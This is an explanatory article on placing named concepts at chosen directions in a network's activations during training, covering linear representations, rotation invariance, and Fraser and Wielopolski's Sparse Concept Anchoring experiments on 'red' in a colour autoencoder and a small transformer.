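# Shaping where concepts live in a network using weak supervision during pretraining

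## Concepts as directions, and what it means to place one

Concept placement means training a neural network so that it represents a chosen concept at a location the developers picked before training. A concept is any property of an input or output that people can name and label, such as "red" for a colour or "about biology" for a paragraph. Researchers who study the insides of networks mostly work in the opposite order, searching for a concept after the network has been trained. Placing a concept requires labels during training, and good labels are scarce for most concepts of interest. The methods therefore rely on weak supervision, which means training with labels that are few, incomplete, partly wrong or coarser than what they describe. For example, a whole document might be labelled "about biology" when only one paragraph is.

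### Activations and directions

Each layer of a network turns one list of numbers into another. The lists between input and output are the network's activations. A layer that produces d numbers gives every input a position in a d-dimensional activation space, and d ranges from four or five in the smallest experimental networks to tens of thousands in large language models.

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a vector for each token position from the bottom layer to the top. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe this vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back through another linear map. At any depth, the stream is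 the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers have added.

A direction is a vector of length one in activation space. The projection of an activation z on a direction v is the dot product z · v, which measures how far z extends along v. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (2, 1) has projection 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and the activation (−1, 0.5) has projection −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2. If v is the direction for "red", the input that produced (2, 1) is strongly red and the input that produced (−1, 0.5) is hardly red at all. Subtracting the projection times v from an activation removes the concept. For the first activation, this gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has projection zero on v. Doing this subtraction while the model runs is called suppression, and it is reversible because it doesn't change the weights.

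This arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a concept will have a direction. The idea that concepts often do is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it goes back to word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists concepts that researchers have since found as directions in language models, including film-review sentiment in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, and the latitude and longitude of places in Llama 2. It also lists exceptions. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week on a circle, which takes two dimensions, and several models represent the numbers in an addition problem on a spiral. So the strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent every feature as a direction, is false. The weak form, that they represent some features this way, is well supported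 but is little help in predicting whether the next concept someone tries will have a direction.

How people define the concept matters too. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. A linear readout of whether a square held a black or a white stone was right only 62–75% of the time. When the researchers relabelled the same squares as "my stone" and "your stone", accuracy at the fourth of seven layers rose to 99%. The network had already encoded the information, but in a form that did not match the black and white labels. OthelloGPT learned without concept labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether pressure during training could have made "black" a direction as well.

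### Why training leaves the direction arbitrary

If a concept has a direction, which one it gets is largely an accident. Suppose a hidden activation is z = Ax and the next layer computes y = Bz. If we rotate the hidden space with a matrix Q and undo the rotation in the next layer, A becomes QA and B becomes BQᵀ. The output is then BQᵀQAx, which equals the original BAx because QᵀQ is the identity. In the example above, a quarter turn sends (2, 1) to (−1, 2) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6), and the projection is still 0.8 + 1.2 = 2. The training objective depends only on outputs, so it doesn't favor one orientation over another.

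The trick fails wherever a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. A function that sets negative numbers to zero would leave (2, 1) unchanged but turn (−1, 2) into (0, 2). In a transformer, these functions sit inside the layers, between the map that reads from the residual stream and the map that writes to it, so the stream itself can still be rotated. RMSNorm, a common form of normalization, rescales a vector by its length, which rotation doesn't change. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for compressing language models, avoids this problem by converting a LayerNorm network into an equivalent RMSNorm one.

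Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried the rotation on a trained model with 200 million parameters. They multiplied every matrix that touches the residual stream by a random rotation or its inverse. The test loss started at about 3.02 and changed by far less than it does between two training runs with different random seeds.

Separate training runs end up in different orientations. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter language model, that differed in their random seed. A sparse autoencoder (a dictionary of directions) fitted to one copy's activations reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant guess would. A single rotation, fitted on one batch of activations, restored the reconstruction almost completely, and that rotation statistically resembled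 a random one. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, found a similar result in GPT-2-class models of 125 million parameters. Two training runs held their concepts in frames 89.7° apart on average, compared with about 91° for unrelated frames. McCann says the result still needs to be tested in models above ten billion parameters.

Training does, however, favour some individual coordinates. In the 200-million-parameter model, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates out of 1,280 with extreme values, which should not happen if the axes are meaningless. Elhage and colleagues provisionally attribute this to Adam, the standard optimizer, because it rescales the update to each weight separately. The follow-up post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which the parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterwards. Plain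 gradient descent yields the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam yields a different one. Still, a preference for certain axes does not determine which concept goes on which axis, and models trained with random rotations built into the residual stream performed as well as normal ones.

If the orientation is free, developers can try to fix it. Oskin drew a random set of 768 perpendicular axes before training and added a penalty on correlations between the activation's coordinates along those axes in the first half of the network. Seven of eight runs converged, and all seven adopted the prescribed axes. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 19.1 to 19.5, and accuracy on a word-prediction benchmark stayed level. The experiment used no concept labels, so it fixed the axes without assigning a concept to any of them. It also included two other changes to the training,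 one of them a fixed rotation inserted halfway up the network. Still, it is decent evidence that a small language model can work in a coordinate frame chosen before training.

### Why choose the direction beforehand

The same freedom makes a placed direction, one that developers assign to a concept before training, less impressive than it sounds. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that any quantity that changes when the weights change but the function does not is a property of the coordinates, not the model. Red's position relative to the first axis is such a quantity, because anyone who knows where red lies in a finished network can rotate it onto that axis without changing the function. Placing a concept during training is therefore only worthwhile if it achieves more than this.

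The case for choosing a concept's location is that it can be hard to find everywhere a trained model represents that concept. Suppose researchers find features for the Golden Gate Bridge in a trained model, and suppressing them makes the model mention the bridge less. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a post on the method that much of the later evidence concerns, asks how they would know they had found all of them. A network may have several versions of a concept for different contexts, or may have mixed it with others so that no clean direction exists. Suppressing only the version they found would leave the rest in place. The post proposes reserving a location in advance and encouraging the concept to form there, which also lets developers plan the intervention before the model exists. Only a few concepts would need this treatment, since only a small share of what a large model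 represents bears on safety, and the rest of the space could organize itself as usual.

Sandy Fraser, an independent researcher in Melbourne, began this line of work with a proposal in 2025. In the version on the funding site Manifund, Fraser promises "known concept locations before deployment (no search required)" and, in the longer term, the removal of dangerous abilities without damaging the network overall. Jesse Hoogland of the research group Timaeus, a former employer of Fraser's, recommended the proposal to a funder, arguing that harmful structure is hard to remove once training has put it in. One of Hoogland's reservations was whether the method would transfer from toy systems to real ones.

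Placing a concept tells developers where one copy of it should be, but does not rule out a second copy somewhere else. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) lists as an open question whether a transformer could bypass a placed concept through its residual connections. Missed copies are therefore a concern for placed concepts too, and only a test on the trained model can show whether any exist.

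### Two ways to train on a label

Developers place a concept by adding an auxiliary loss, computed from internal activations and concept labels, to the main training objective. The total is the task loss plus λ times this concept loss, where λ sets the concept loss's weight. The concept loss has two basic forms.

A classification loss uses the projection to predict whether the concept is present. The predicted probability is σ(z · v), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the loss is −log σ(z · v) for an example with the concept and −log(1 − σ(z · v)) for one without it. (In practice there is also a scale and an offset.) Linear probes, the readouts that researchers fit to finished models, use the same formula. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives the example of a language model whose log-odds of answering in French are a linear function of its activation. Researchers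 fit a probe by learning v without changing the network, whereas developers place a concept by holding v fixed and training the network.

An attraction loss, or anchor loss, pulls labelled activations z towards a fixed vector v. The loss is 1 − cos(z, v), where the cosine is the projection of z onto v divided by the length of z. It is 0 when z points along v, 1 when they are perpendicular, and 2 when they are opposite. Fraser and Wielopolski apply this loss only to examples that carry the label. Fraser's first experiments, in *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, used ordinary distance to a fixed point, though Fraser acknowledges that cosine might have suited a spherical space better. Fraser also credits earlier related methods, such as a face recognition loss that draws each person's images towards a learned centre.

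The classification loss depends only on an activation's projection onto v, while the attraction loss depends on the activation's whole direction. Let v = (1, 0), and compare the labelled activations (2, 0) and (2, 10). Both have projection 2, so the classification loss is 0.13 for each. The attraction loss is 0 for (2, 0) and 0.80 for (2, 10), because most of the second activation is orthogonal to v. Under a classification loss, the rest of the activation can hold whatever the task needs, including another copy of the concept. An attraction loss penalizes the rest, which discourages a second copy in the same activation but may also remove useful information. A network can also minimize the attraction loss trivially by mapping every input to v, so the task itself or another loss term has to keep unlabelled examples away from v. A classification loss does this itself, provided that there are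 reliable examples without the concept.

Yao and colleagues stress that a vector for reading a concept out of an activation and a vector for adding the concept to it are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as a list of d numbers. Suppose examples with the concept average (2, 3) and examples without it average (0, 0). The concept can be read well enough from the first axis, but it moves the activation mostly along the second, so suppressing the first would leave that part untouched. An attraction loss penalizes this arrangement, whereas a classification loss can still be low.

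### Four things to measure

Whether placement has worked is not one question, and a good score on one measurement can sit beside a bad score on another. Four of them cover most of what developers would want to know:

1. Does the concept align with the placed direction? Compare projections on v for new inputs with and without the concept.
2. Is the direction exclusive, meaning that it carries its concept and nothing else? Check whether other concepts also change the projection, and whether removing the direction damages them.
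3. Does the model use the concept there? Suppress the direction and see whether the outputs that depend on the concept get worse.
4. What happens to task performance? Train the same network without the auxiliary loss, over several seeds, and compare.

Fraser and Wielopolski found alignment without exclusivity in their colour experiments. They placed red on the first axis of a tiny network that compresses and reconstructs colours, then applied weight ablation, permanently zeroing the weights that write to and read from that axis. This destroyed red as intended but damaged cyan just as badly, because nothing had stopped the network from also using the axis for cyan.

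A direction can also be aligned and exclusive without affecting the network's output. For example, a network might write the strength of a concept into two coordinates, while its later layers read only the second. The first coordinate could track the concept perfectly and carry nothing else, but suppressing it would not change the output. Someone who measured only activations would conclude that the placement had succeeded.

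Standard benchmarks of task performance can miss a change in the network. In a separate experiment, Oskin trained models in which every layer had to point towards the final prediction. Perplexity and scores on two language benchmarks stayed within the normal range, but the number of dimensions effectively used in the first half of the network fell from about twenty-five to fourteen. Oskin leaves open whether the missing dimensions would matter in a larger model or on a task that needs them.

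## Pulling labelled examples towards a chosen direction: experiments with colours

Sparse Concept Anchoring combines an anchor loss on a few labelled examples with other losses that shape the activations of every example. Fraser and Wielopolski released it as a preprint in December 2025 and published it in workshop proceedings in April 2026. Their test network is an autoencoder, which passes its input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs the input from that layer's activations. The inputs are colours, each given as red, green and blue values from 0 to 1, and the concept to place is "red".

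The network is an easy case, both because it has only a few hundred weights and because all information about the colour has to pass through the four or five numbers in its middle layer. The narrow layer leaves few places for a second copy of "red" to form, whereas a transformer has many more.

### The terms of the loss

The network first normalizes the middle layer's activation z by dividing it by its length, giving ẑ = z/|z|. Every activation then lies on a sphere of radius one, and the projection ẑ · v is the cosine of the angle between the activation and the placed direction v. Normalizing removes one dimension, so three numbers would leave only the two-dimensional surface of an ordinary sphere. Colours vary in three dimensions, so the middle layer needs at least four numbers to keep them all distinct.

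A separation loss stops the activations from bunching together. For each pair of activations in a batch of 64, it takes the cosine of the angle between them, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and raises it to the 100th power. Two activations 10° apart contribute 0.47, while two 30° apart contribute 0.001. So the loss pushes close neighbours apart and has almost no influence on the overall arrangement.

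The anchor loss for examples labelled "red" is 1 − ẑ · v, with v = (1, 0, 0, 0). For concepts that need more than one dimension, such as the circle of hues, a subspace loss penalizes the part of a labelled activation that lies outside a chosen set of axes D. This loss is essentially the sum of ẑᵢ² over the axes not in D. The network can arrange the activations in any way within D.

Two repulsion losses push activations away from a chosen subspace or direction. The anti-subspace loss penalizes the part of an activation that lies inside D, essentially the sum of ẑᵢ² over the axes in D. The anti-anchor loss penalizes activations that lean towards a forbidden direction, which in these experiments is −v, the point opposite red. Both losses apply to every example, including red ones, so neither needs labels.

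Fraser and Wielopolski build two designs from these parts, where each λ is a weight that changes during training:

- **Anchored design**, four dimensions: L = reconstruction error + λ₁ · separation + λ₂ · anchor + λ₃ · subspace
- **Isolated design**, five dimensions: L = reconstruction error + λ₁ · separation + λ₂ · anchor + λ₄ · anti-subspace + λ₅ · anti-anchor

They intend the anchored design for suppression and the isolated design for weight ablation.

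### 512 colours and about 83 labels

The training colours form a grid with eight levels each of red, green and blue, which makes 512 colours. Each time a colour comes up in training, a random draw decides whether it carries the label "red". For a colour with components r, g and b, the probability is

p = 0.08 × [r(1 − g/2 − b/2)]⁸

Pure red gets the label 8% of the time, orange (1, 0.5, 0) 0.8% of the time, and yellow (1, 1, 0) 0.03% of the time. White never gets it. Fraser and Wielopolski chose this scheme to imitate the scarce and imprecise labels that developers could expect for text. The errors are mild, though, since nearly every colour that wrongly gets the label is close to red.

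A training run consists of 1,501 batches of 64, or 96,064 presentations of a colour. About 83 of those carry the red label, which gives the figure of 0.09%. That figure counts presentations, and each colour comes up about 188 times per run. According to the formula, pure red alone should collect about 15 labels, and around 30 different colours should get at least one. So the labels reach roughly 6% of the distinct colours, the ones nearest to the concept. A language model trains on most passages only once or a few times, so labelling 0.09% of its passages would be a different test, and probably a harder one.

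The main suppression experiment also used a second label, "vibrant", for saturated and bright colours, and a subspace loss drew these colours towards the first two axes. Each run had 108 vibrant labels on average, according to the project's lab notebook for the experiment, *Experiment 2.4.1*, which brings the total to 190 labelled presentations, or 0.2%. The vibrant labels were mainly meant to arrange the hues in a recognizable colour wheel. Suppression worked nearly as well without them in *Experiment 2.5.1*, a second set of 60 runs.

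### Suppressing red

Suppression in these experiments is one-sided. It removes the component along v only where that component is positive:

ẑ′ = ẑ − max(0, ẑ · v) v

Activations on the far side of the sphere stay as they are. This turns out to matter a great deal for cyan.

A well-anchored red sits at v, so suppression turns it into the zero vector, the centre of the sphere. No activation was there during training, and the decoder's output at that point depends on its biases. If it outputs middle grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), each channel is off by 0.5 from the true colour, (1, 0, 0), and the mean squared error is 0.25. The error for red rose by 0.28 in the model that Fraser and Wielopolski selected for presentation, by 0.23 in the best model without vibrant labels, and by 0.21 in the best isolated model. So 0.25 is a decent estimate, but the decoder need not output grey at the centre, and Fraser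 and Wielopolski acknowledge that the reliance on decoder biases limits how far the method generalizes.

The geometry also predicts how much suppression should damage other colours. Suppression moves an activation by a distance equal to its projection on v. If the decoder is roughly linear over that distance, the output moves in proportion, so the squared error grows with the square of the projection. Fraser and Wielopolski therefore score the intervention by R², the share of the variation in reconstruction error that squared similarity to red accounts for. They compute each colour's similarity to red from its hue, saturation and brightness. Among fully saturated colours, orange scores 2/3, yellow 1/3, and everything from lime to purple zero.

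Across 60 runs with different random seeds, R² averaged 0.95 and ranged from 0.88 to 0.99. Without the vibrant labels, the average was 0.92 and the lowest score 0.85. These are good results for such sparse labels, and no run failed. Training also placed red accurately, with an average final anchor loss of 0.003, which corresponds to an angle of about 4° from the chosen direction.

However, R² measures the pattern of damage, not the amount. An intervention that did a third as much damage to every colour would get the same R², so the error for red is also needed.

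### Why deleting red also deleted cyan

In the anchored design, weight ablation destroyed cyan as well as red. The table shows how much reconstruction error increased in the selected models. Two of these models come from the anchored design's best run and one comes from the isolated design's best run.

| Colour | Anchored, suppression | Anchored, ablation | Isolated, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
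| Orange | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Yellow | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Green | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Teal | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Azure | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Blue | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Magenta | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Pink | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Middle grey | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The second column is nearly symmetrical. Teal and azure are degraded as much as orange and pink, and cyan as much as red. The network had arranged the hues in a wheel, with cyan at −v, directly opposite red, so zeroing the axis removes both.

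So suppression spared cyan only because the formula ignores negative projections. The axis carried cyan in both cases, and subtracting the whole projection, as suppression is usually defined, would have damaged cyan too. The clean suppression result therefore shows only that red has one end of the axis to itself, which is weaker than having the whole axis to itself.

When Fraser left out the vibrant labels, ablation still raised cyan's error by 0.25, so those labels were not the cause. No term in the loss involved cyan or pulled anything towards −v. The reconstruction task was enough to put red's complementary colour there. It is easy to guess which colour will end up opposite red, but it isn't obvious what to check for a concept like "about biology".

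The expected error for ablation is 1/3 rather than 1/4 because ablation happens before normalization. For example, a red input might have the activation (3, 0.02, −0.01, 0.03) at that point. Zeroing the first axis leaves (0, 0.02, −0.01, 0.03), which has length 0.037. Normalization then scales this up to length 1, giving (0, 0.53, −0.27, 0.80). This points in a more or less arbitrary direction, so the decoder produces some other colour. If that colour is random, each output channel is a random number u between 0 and 1. The true value of each channel is 0 or 1, and in either case the average squared error equals the average of u², which is 1/3.

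One comparison supports this account of why the two interventions differ. In the anchored model, Fraser also tried rotating activations away from red while keeping them on the sphere. The error for red rose by 0.333, the same as under ablation to all nine decimals in the notebook, while the error for cyan did not rise. When activations fall to the centre of the sphere instead, the error for red rises by about 0.25.

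However, the closeness of 0.34 to 1/3 is weaker evidence than it looks. One third is the average error when red is sent to a random colour, whereas a trained network sends red to one particular colour. Black, yellow and magenta each differ from red in a single channel, so sending red to any of them also gives an error of exactly 1/3. That seems to be what happened in the anchored model, where the error after ablation was 0.333333. The error can also exceed 1/3, which Fraser and Wielopolski call a theoretical bound. Sending red to white would give 2/3 and sending it to cyan would give 1, and the isolated model's 0.343 is already slightly above 1/3.

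This affects the larger claim in *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* that the method is one of the few where geometry bounds the side effects of ablation in advance, so they don't have to be measured afterwards. The 1/3 concerns the damage to red, which is the intended effect. The effect on other colours depends on how much of each lies on the axis, and in the anchored design only the measurement revealed that cyan was there.

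Ablation may also leave a trace in the lengths of activations. In the example above, the red input's activation has a length of 0.037 before normalization, whereas an ordinary input's might be around 3. Fraser and Wielopolski point out that an attacker could look for unusually short activations to find which inputs the missing capability used to handle. They leave open whether this would help anyone restore the capability.

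### Clearing the axis before filling it

*Experiment 2.8* tried to fix this by adding an anti-anchor loss at −v, the point opposite red, still in four dimensions. This cleared the far side of the sphere as intended, but many greys, pinks and greens ended up on red's side. Ablation then damaged colours all over the cube, though not cyan. Greys came out much too bright, and the median error rose from about 0.00001 to 0.044.

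*Experiment 2.9* achieved a clean deletion by adding a fifth dimension to the middle layer, a second nonlinear layer to each half of the network, and a label for greyish colours that kept them off the first two axes. Ablation now affected only colours near red, and the median error afterwards was 0.00014. The notebook attributes the improvement to the extra capacity, but the grey labels were added at the same time and each of these experiments was run only once, so the comparison can't show which change was responsible.

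A geometric argument explains the need for at least the fifth dimension. After ablation, a four-dimensional activation has three coordinates left, and normalization puts them on the surface of an ordinary sphere. That surface is two-dimensional, while colours vary in three ways, so the decoder can't tell all the remaining colours apart, however well training went. Five dimensions leave four coordinates and a three-dimensional surface, which is just enough. Reserving a direction always leaves less capacity for everything else, but the loss that is decisive in a four-dimensional network is small in a language model with thousands of dimensions.

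The grey labels required labelling something other than the target concept, so *Experiment 2.10* replaced them with the anti-subspace loss, which pushes every colour off the red axis without any labels. In the first version, the repulsion and the anchor opposed each other throughout training. Red ended up isolated, but neighbouring warm colours had almost no presence on the axis, so deleting it barely affected them. Fraser solved this by starting training with the anti-subspace weight at 0.25 and the anchor switched off. By the middle of training, the anti-subspace weight has dropped to 0.03 and the anchor weight has risen to 0.15. The network first learns to represent all colours without the reserved axis, and red then moves onto it.

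In this version, ablation left the other colours intact, but the largest error was only 0.07, so it fell far short of removing red. The final isolated design brought back the anti-anchor loss alongside the anti-subspace loss. In the selected model from *Experiment 2.9.1*, the error for red rose by 0.34 and the error for cyan didn't rise.

Pushing a concept away from an axis might make the network store it elsewhere. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* answers a version of this objection by arguing that the method adds no training signal against representing any concept, only a hint about where to put it. This is true of the anchor loss but less clearly true of the repulsion losses, which penalize even reds for using the red axis. A network could satisfy those losses by storing red on the other four axes. Ablation removed red from the selected model, so that model did not keep a usable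 copy there. The outcome could be different with weaker anchoring late in training or more room for a copy.

The same approach can remove a concept that occupies several dimensions. In another experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski drew vibrant colours towards two axes, without anchoring red, and then ablated both axes. The error rose by 0.33 for red, 0.31 for cyan, 0.16 for lime and 0.19 for purple, while black, grey and white stayed intact. Suppressing the two axes gave a similar pattern, with the error for red rising by 0.18. This is slightly less than total removal would produce, because the grey that best approximates pure red, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), has an error of 0.22. A network with an error of 0.18 must still be producing something slightly reddish.

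### Sixty runs and one selected model

The most prominent scores, an R² of 0.99 for suppression and 0.98 for ablation, come from selected models. From each set of 60 runs, Fraser and Wielopolski kept those that no other run beat on every measure, then chose the one with the highest R².

| | Average R² | Standard deviation | Lowest | Selected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression, anchored design | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
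| Ablation, isolated design | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.98 |

The selection matters for ablation but hardly at all for suppression. In the worst ablation run, which scored 0.06, the damage had almost nothing to do with similarity to red. Yet the paper reports that all 60 runs produced the intended geometry, though with more variation than in the anchored design. If so, a network can have the intended geometry and still respond badly when someone zeroes the axis. Fraser and Wielopolski attribute the variation to normalization, which redistributes whatever ablation leaves behind, and suggest replacing the removed component with a well-chosen constant.

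The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the scores use different powers of similarity. The suppression score uses the square, which follows from the geometry. The ablation score uses the cube, which fitted the observed errors, but the explanation for it, based on normalization, is a hypothesis.

The autoencoder trains in a minute or two, so it is easy to train 60 and pick the best. A developer who pretrains a large model only once can't choose among runs, and based on these figures would have reason to trust reversible suppression more than permanent ablation.

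The 60 runs also depended on manual tuning done beforehand, which their results don't reflect. Fraser and Wielopolski found no fixed set of loss weights that worked in any of the experiments, so they set schedules by hand, watching how the activations moved during training and adjusting the weights until they got the geometry they wanted. In the isolated design, the anchor and the two repulsion losses needed ten hand-chosen points, each specifying a weight at a particular training step. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* describes this as manageable and predicts schedules of similar complexity for language models.

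That may be optimistic, because Fraser and Wielopolski could see the whole dataset in its true colours at every stage and tell at a glance whether an activation was in the wrong place. This gave them much more information than the 83 noisy labels did, but a label count doesn't include it. Someone tuning a schedule for an abstract concept in text would have no such picture, and each attempt would take far longer.

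All the schedules switch off the concept losses at step 1,425, so the last 75 steps train on reconstruction alone. The placement persisted through those steps, which suggests that it doesn't need constant enforcement. But 75 steps is only 5% of the run, and the experiments don't test whether red would stay in place during much longer training without the concept losses.

The effect of anchoring on the main task is hard to judge from these experiments. Measuring it would require a network trained without anchoring, but the "baseline" in the notebooks is the same anchored network before the intervention. Reconstruction errors before any intervention were close to zero in the anchored design and averaged 0.0001 in the isolated one, with a worst case of 0.0023. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* acknowledges that the method required longer training runs, and that 96,064 presentations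 is a lot for such a simple network.

Fraser and Wielopolski describe the method as robust to label noise, but neither the paper's appendices nor the notebooks for its main experiments include a sweep over the number of labels or their error rate. All the main runs use the same labelling formula. The number of red labels varied by chance, from 64 to 104 in the suppression runs, and the selected model had 73, fewer than average. An earlier version of the experiment, in *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, labelled pure red about 50% of the time, compared with 8% in the later version, and both placed red successfully. But the anchor loss and the normalization also changed between the two versions. The results show that about 83 labels of this kind are enough for a colour autoencoder, but not how many fewer would do or how wrong the labels could be before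 the placement failed.

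## The same method in the residual stream of a small transformer

In 2026 Fraser repeated the red experiment in a small transformer with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream. It differs from the autoencoder in two ways that matter for placement. It has no narrow layer that all information about a colour must pass through. It also has a separate state, or residual-stream vector, for every token at every depth, so developers who want red at v have to decide which of those states should point there.

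### Colour equations

The training text consists of equations such as "red + blue = purple", and the model learns to predict the colour after the equals sign. The vocabulary has 216 colours, made from six levels each of red, green and blue, and each colour is a single token. The model never receives colour values. It is a simplified version of nGPT, a transformer that keeps every state at length one, so a state's projection on v is again a cosine.

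Fraser chose this setup after several trials without anchoring, reported in the progress updates on Manifund's *concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*. With 216 colours, the model was almost perfect on equations it had not seen in training. A grid of 27 colours was too coarse to express the mixtures properly.

The unanchored model learned how the colours relate from the equations alone. Fraser fitted a linear probe to the embeddings (the tokens' starting vectors) of all the colours but one, used it to predict the red, green and blue values of the colour left out, and repeated this for every colour. The predictions roughly reproduced the colour cube. The cube was not lined up with the coordinate axes, and every colour was nearly perpendicular to every axis. Chance alone would produce this, since two random directions in 64 dimensions typically have a cosine of about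 1/√64 = 0.125. So the first axis was almost empty before anchoring, whereas in the four-dimensional autoencoder cyan was there, opposite red.

This test is easy in one respect, because each colour is a single token. The colour geometry is already present in the embeddings, before the first layer, so anchoring red might involve little more than moving one vector in a lookup table. Fraser acknowledges that such a language isn't a good test of a transformer, and also trained unanchored models on colours with random four-letter names like "vsqv". But the anchored experiments use single tokens, and a concept like "about biology" has no token of its own.

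### Labels for whole equations

Each label applies to a whole equation. In the first experiments, the label depended on the first operand, and equations with pure red as the first operand were again labelled 8% of the time. About 0.12% of training lines were labelled. Pure red was the first operand in 31% of the labelled lines, and the ten reddest colours, including pure red, accounted for 85%.

These figures match the autoencoder's labelling formula. Over the 216 colours, the eighth powers of redness add up to 3.2, of which pure red contributes 1, or 31%. The average label probability is 0.08 × 3.2/216, or 0.12%. So the labels are about as scarce and as noisy as before. The new difficulty is that each label covers five tokens, and usually only one of them is the reason for the label.

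### Other colours follow red

Fraser ran six anchored experiments, fixing the hypotheses for each in advance. Several of the hypotheses failed, and those failures shaped the next designs.

The first design used only the anchor loss, averaged over all the states in a labelled equation. Red moved to the chosen axis, but the other colours moved towards it too. This is probably because "blue", for example, has the same embedding at the bottom of the stream in every equation. Each time "red + blue = purple" is labelled, the loss pulls that embedding towards v, which also affects equations without red. Any colour can appear next to red, so they all drift.

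The second design added the anti-subspace loss, which pushes every state away from both v and −v. This restored the separation, leaving red strongly aligned with v, reddish colours partly aligned, and the rest close to perpendicular. Fraser also tried limiting the anchor loss to the first operand. This worked better than the repulsion loss, and combining the two helped somewhat more, which fits the explanation above. But limiting the anchor loss this way requires knowing which token the label refers to, and developers usually wouldn't know that for ordinary text.

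Keeping the repulsion high for longer contained the drift without making red less distinct. In a later survey of the settings, Fraser could replace the anchor loss's schedule with a constant weight and halve the number of training epochs. The repulsion still needed a schedule, because with a constant weight of the same total strength, alignment no longer rose steadily with redness. This recipe is still simpler than the isolated autoencoder's, which used ten hand-chosen points.

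### Choosing a token with a soft minimum

Under the uniform pull, every position in an equation, including "+" and "=", became aligned with v when the first operand was red. The third design replaces the average over positions with a soft minimum, which concentrates the pull on the states already closest to v.

The function is mellowmax, which Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed for a different purpose, estimating the value of an agent's possible actions. For n values x₁, …, xₙ it is

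mm(x) = (1/ω) log[(e^(ωx₁) + … + e^(ωxₙ))/n]

Mellowmax approaches the ordinary average as ω approaches zero, the maximum as ω becomes large and positive, and the minimum as ω becomes large and negative. Here each x is a state's anchor loss, 1 − cos(z, v), so ω must be negative. Position i's share of the pull is the derivative with respect to xᵢ, which is e^(ωxᵢ) divided by the sum of all n such terms.

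Suppose "red + blue =" carries the label, and the state for "red" is already somewhat closer to v than the others. (The distances and values of ω here are illustrative.)

| Position | Distance from v | Share, plain average | Share, ω = −3 | Share, ω = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.4 | 25% | 61% | 98% |
| + | 1.0 | 25% | 10% | 0.2% |
| blue | 1.0 | 25% | 10% | 0.2% |
| = | 0.8 | 25% | 18% | 2% |
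| Pooled loss | | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

With ω = −10, nearly all of the pull acts on "red", and "blue" hardly moves. The pull brings "red" even closer, which increases its share the next time.

This worked in the colour model. Most of the alignment was now at the first operand, the grading improved, and colours unlike red were about as unaligned as in the unanchored model. In a further experiment, either operand could trigger the label. The pull followed whichever operand was red in each line, and red stood out as clearly as when Fraser specified the position.

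A small initial advantage grows under this loss, so training could in principle have settled on the wrong token, such as "+", which appears in every labelled equation. But "+" also appears in every unlabelled equation, where only the repulsion loss acts on it. The anchor loss applies to 0.12% of the equations containing "+", compared with 8% of those that start with red, a ratio of nearly 70. That difference probably explains why training settled on red. It also suggests that the method could go wrong in text, where many words are common in labelled passages and rare elsewhere without being the concept itself.

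Longer text could also be a problem. Of the pooling settings Fraser tried, only the softest kept the alignment graded in every run. Soft pooling is fine for an equation. If one state is at v and three others are at distance 1, ω = −3 gives the first state 87% of the pull. If a passage of 1,000 tokens has one state at v and the rest at distance 1, that state's share falls to 2%, and the loss is almost a plain average again. Setting ω = −10 would bring the share back to 96%, but sharper pooling spoiled the grading in some of the colour runs. So ω would probably need retuning for longer text, and it isn't clear that one value would give both a focused pull and good grading.

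Training can use a coarse label in other ways besides pooling over positions. For example, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model whose training aggregates a concept's predicted probability over a chunk of text and compares the result with the chunk's label.

### Accuracy stayed level, with a gap in the measurement

All the anchored designs came within 0.02 of the unanchored model's exact-match accuracy, the share of equations for which the model predicts exactly the right colour. Linear probes could still recover the colour cube about as well as before, though Fraser calls that comparison noisy. Fraser also raised the strength of the losses to find where accuracy begins to fall, and reports that the main experiments used strengths well below that point.

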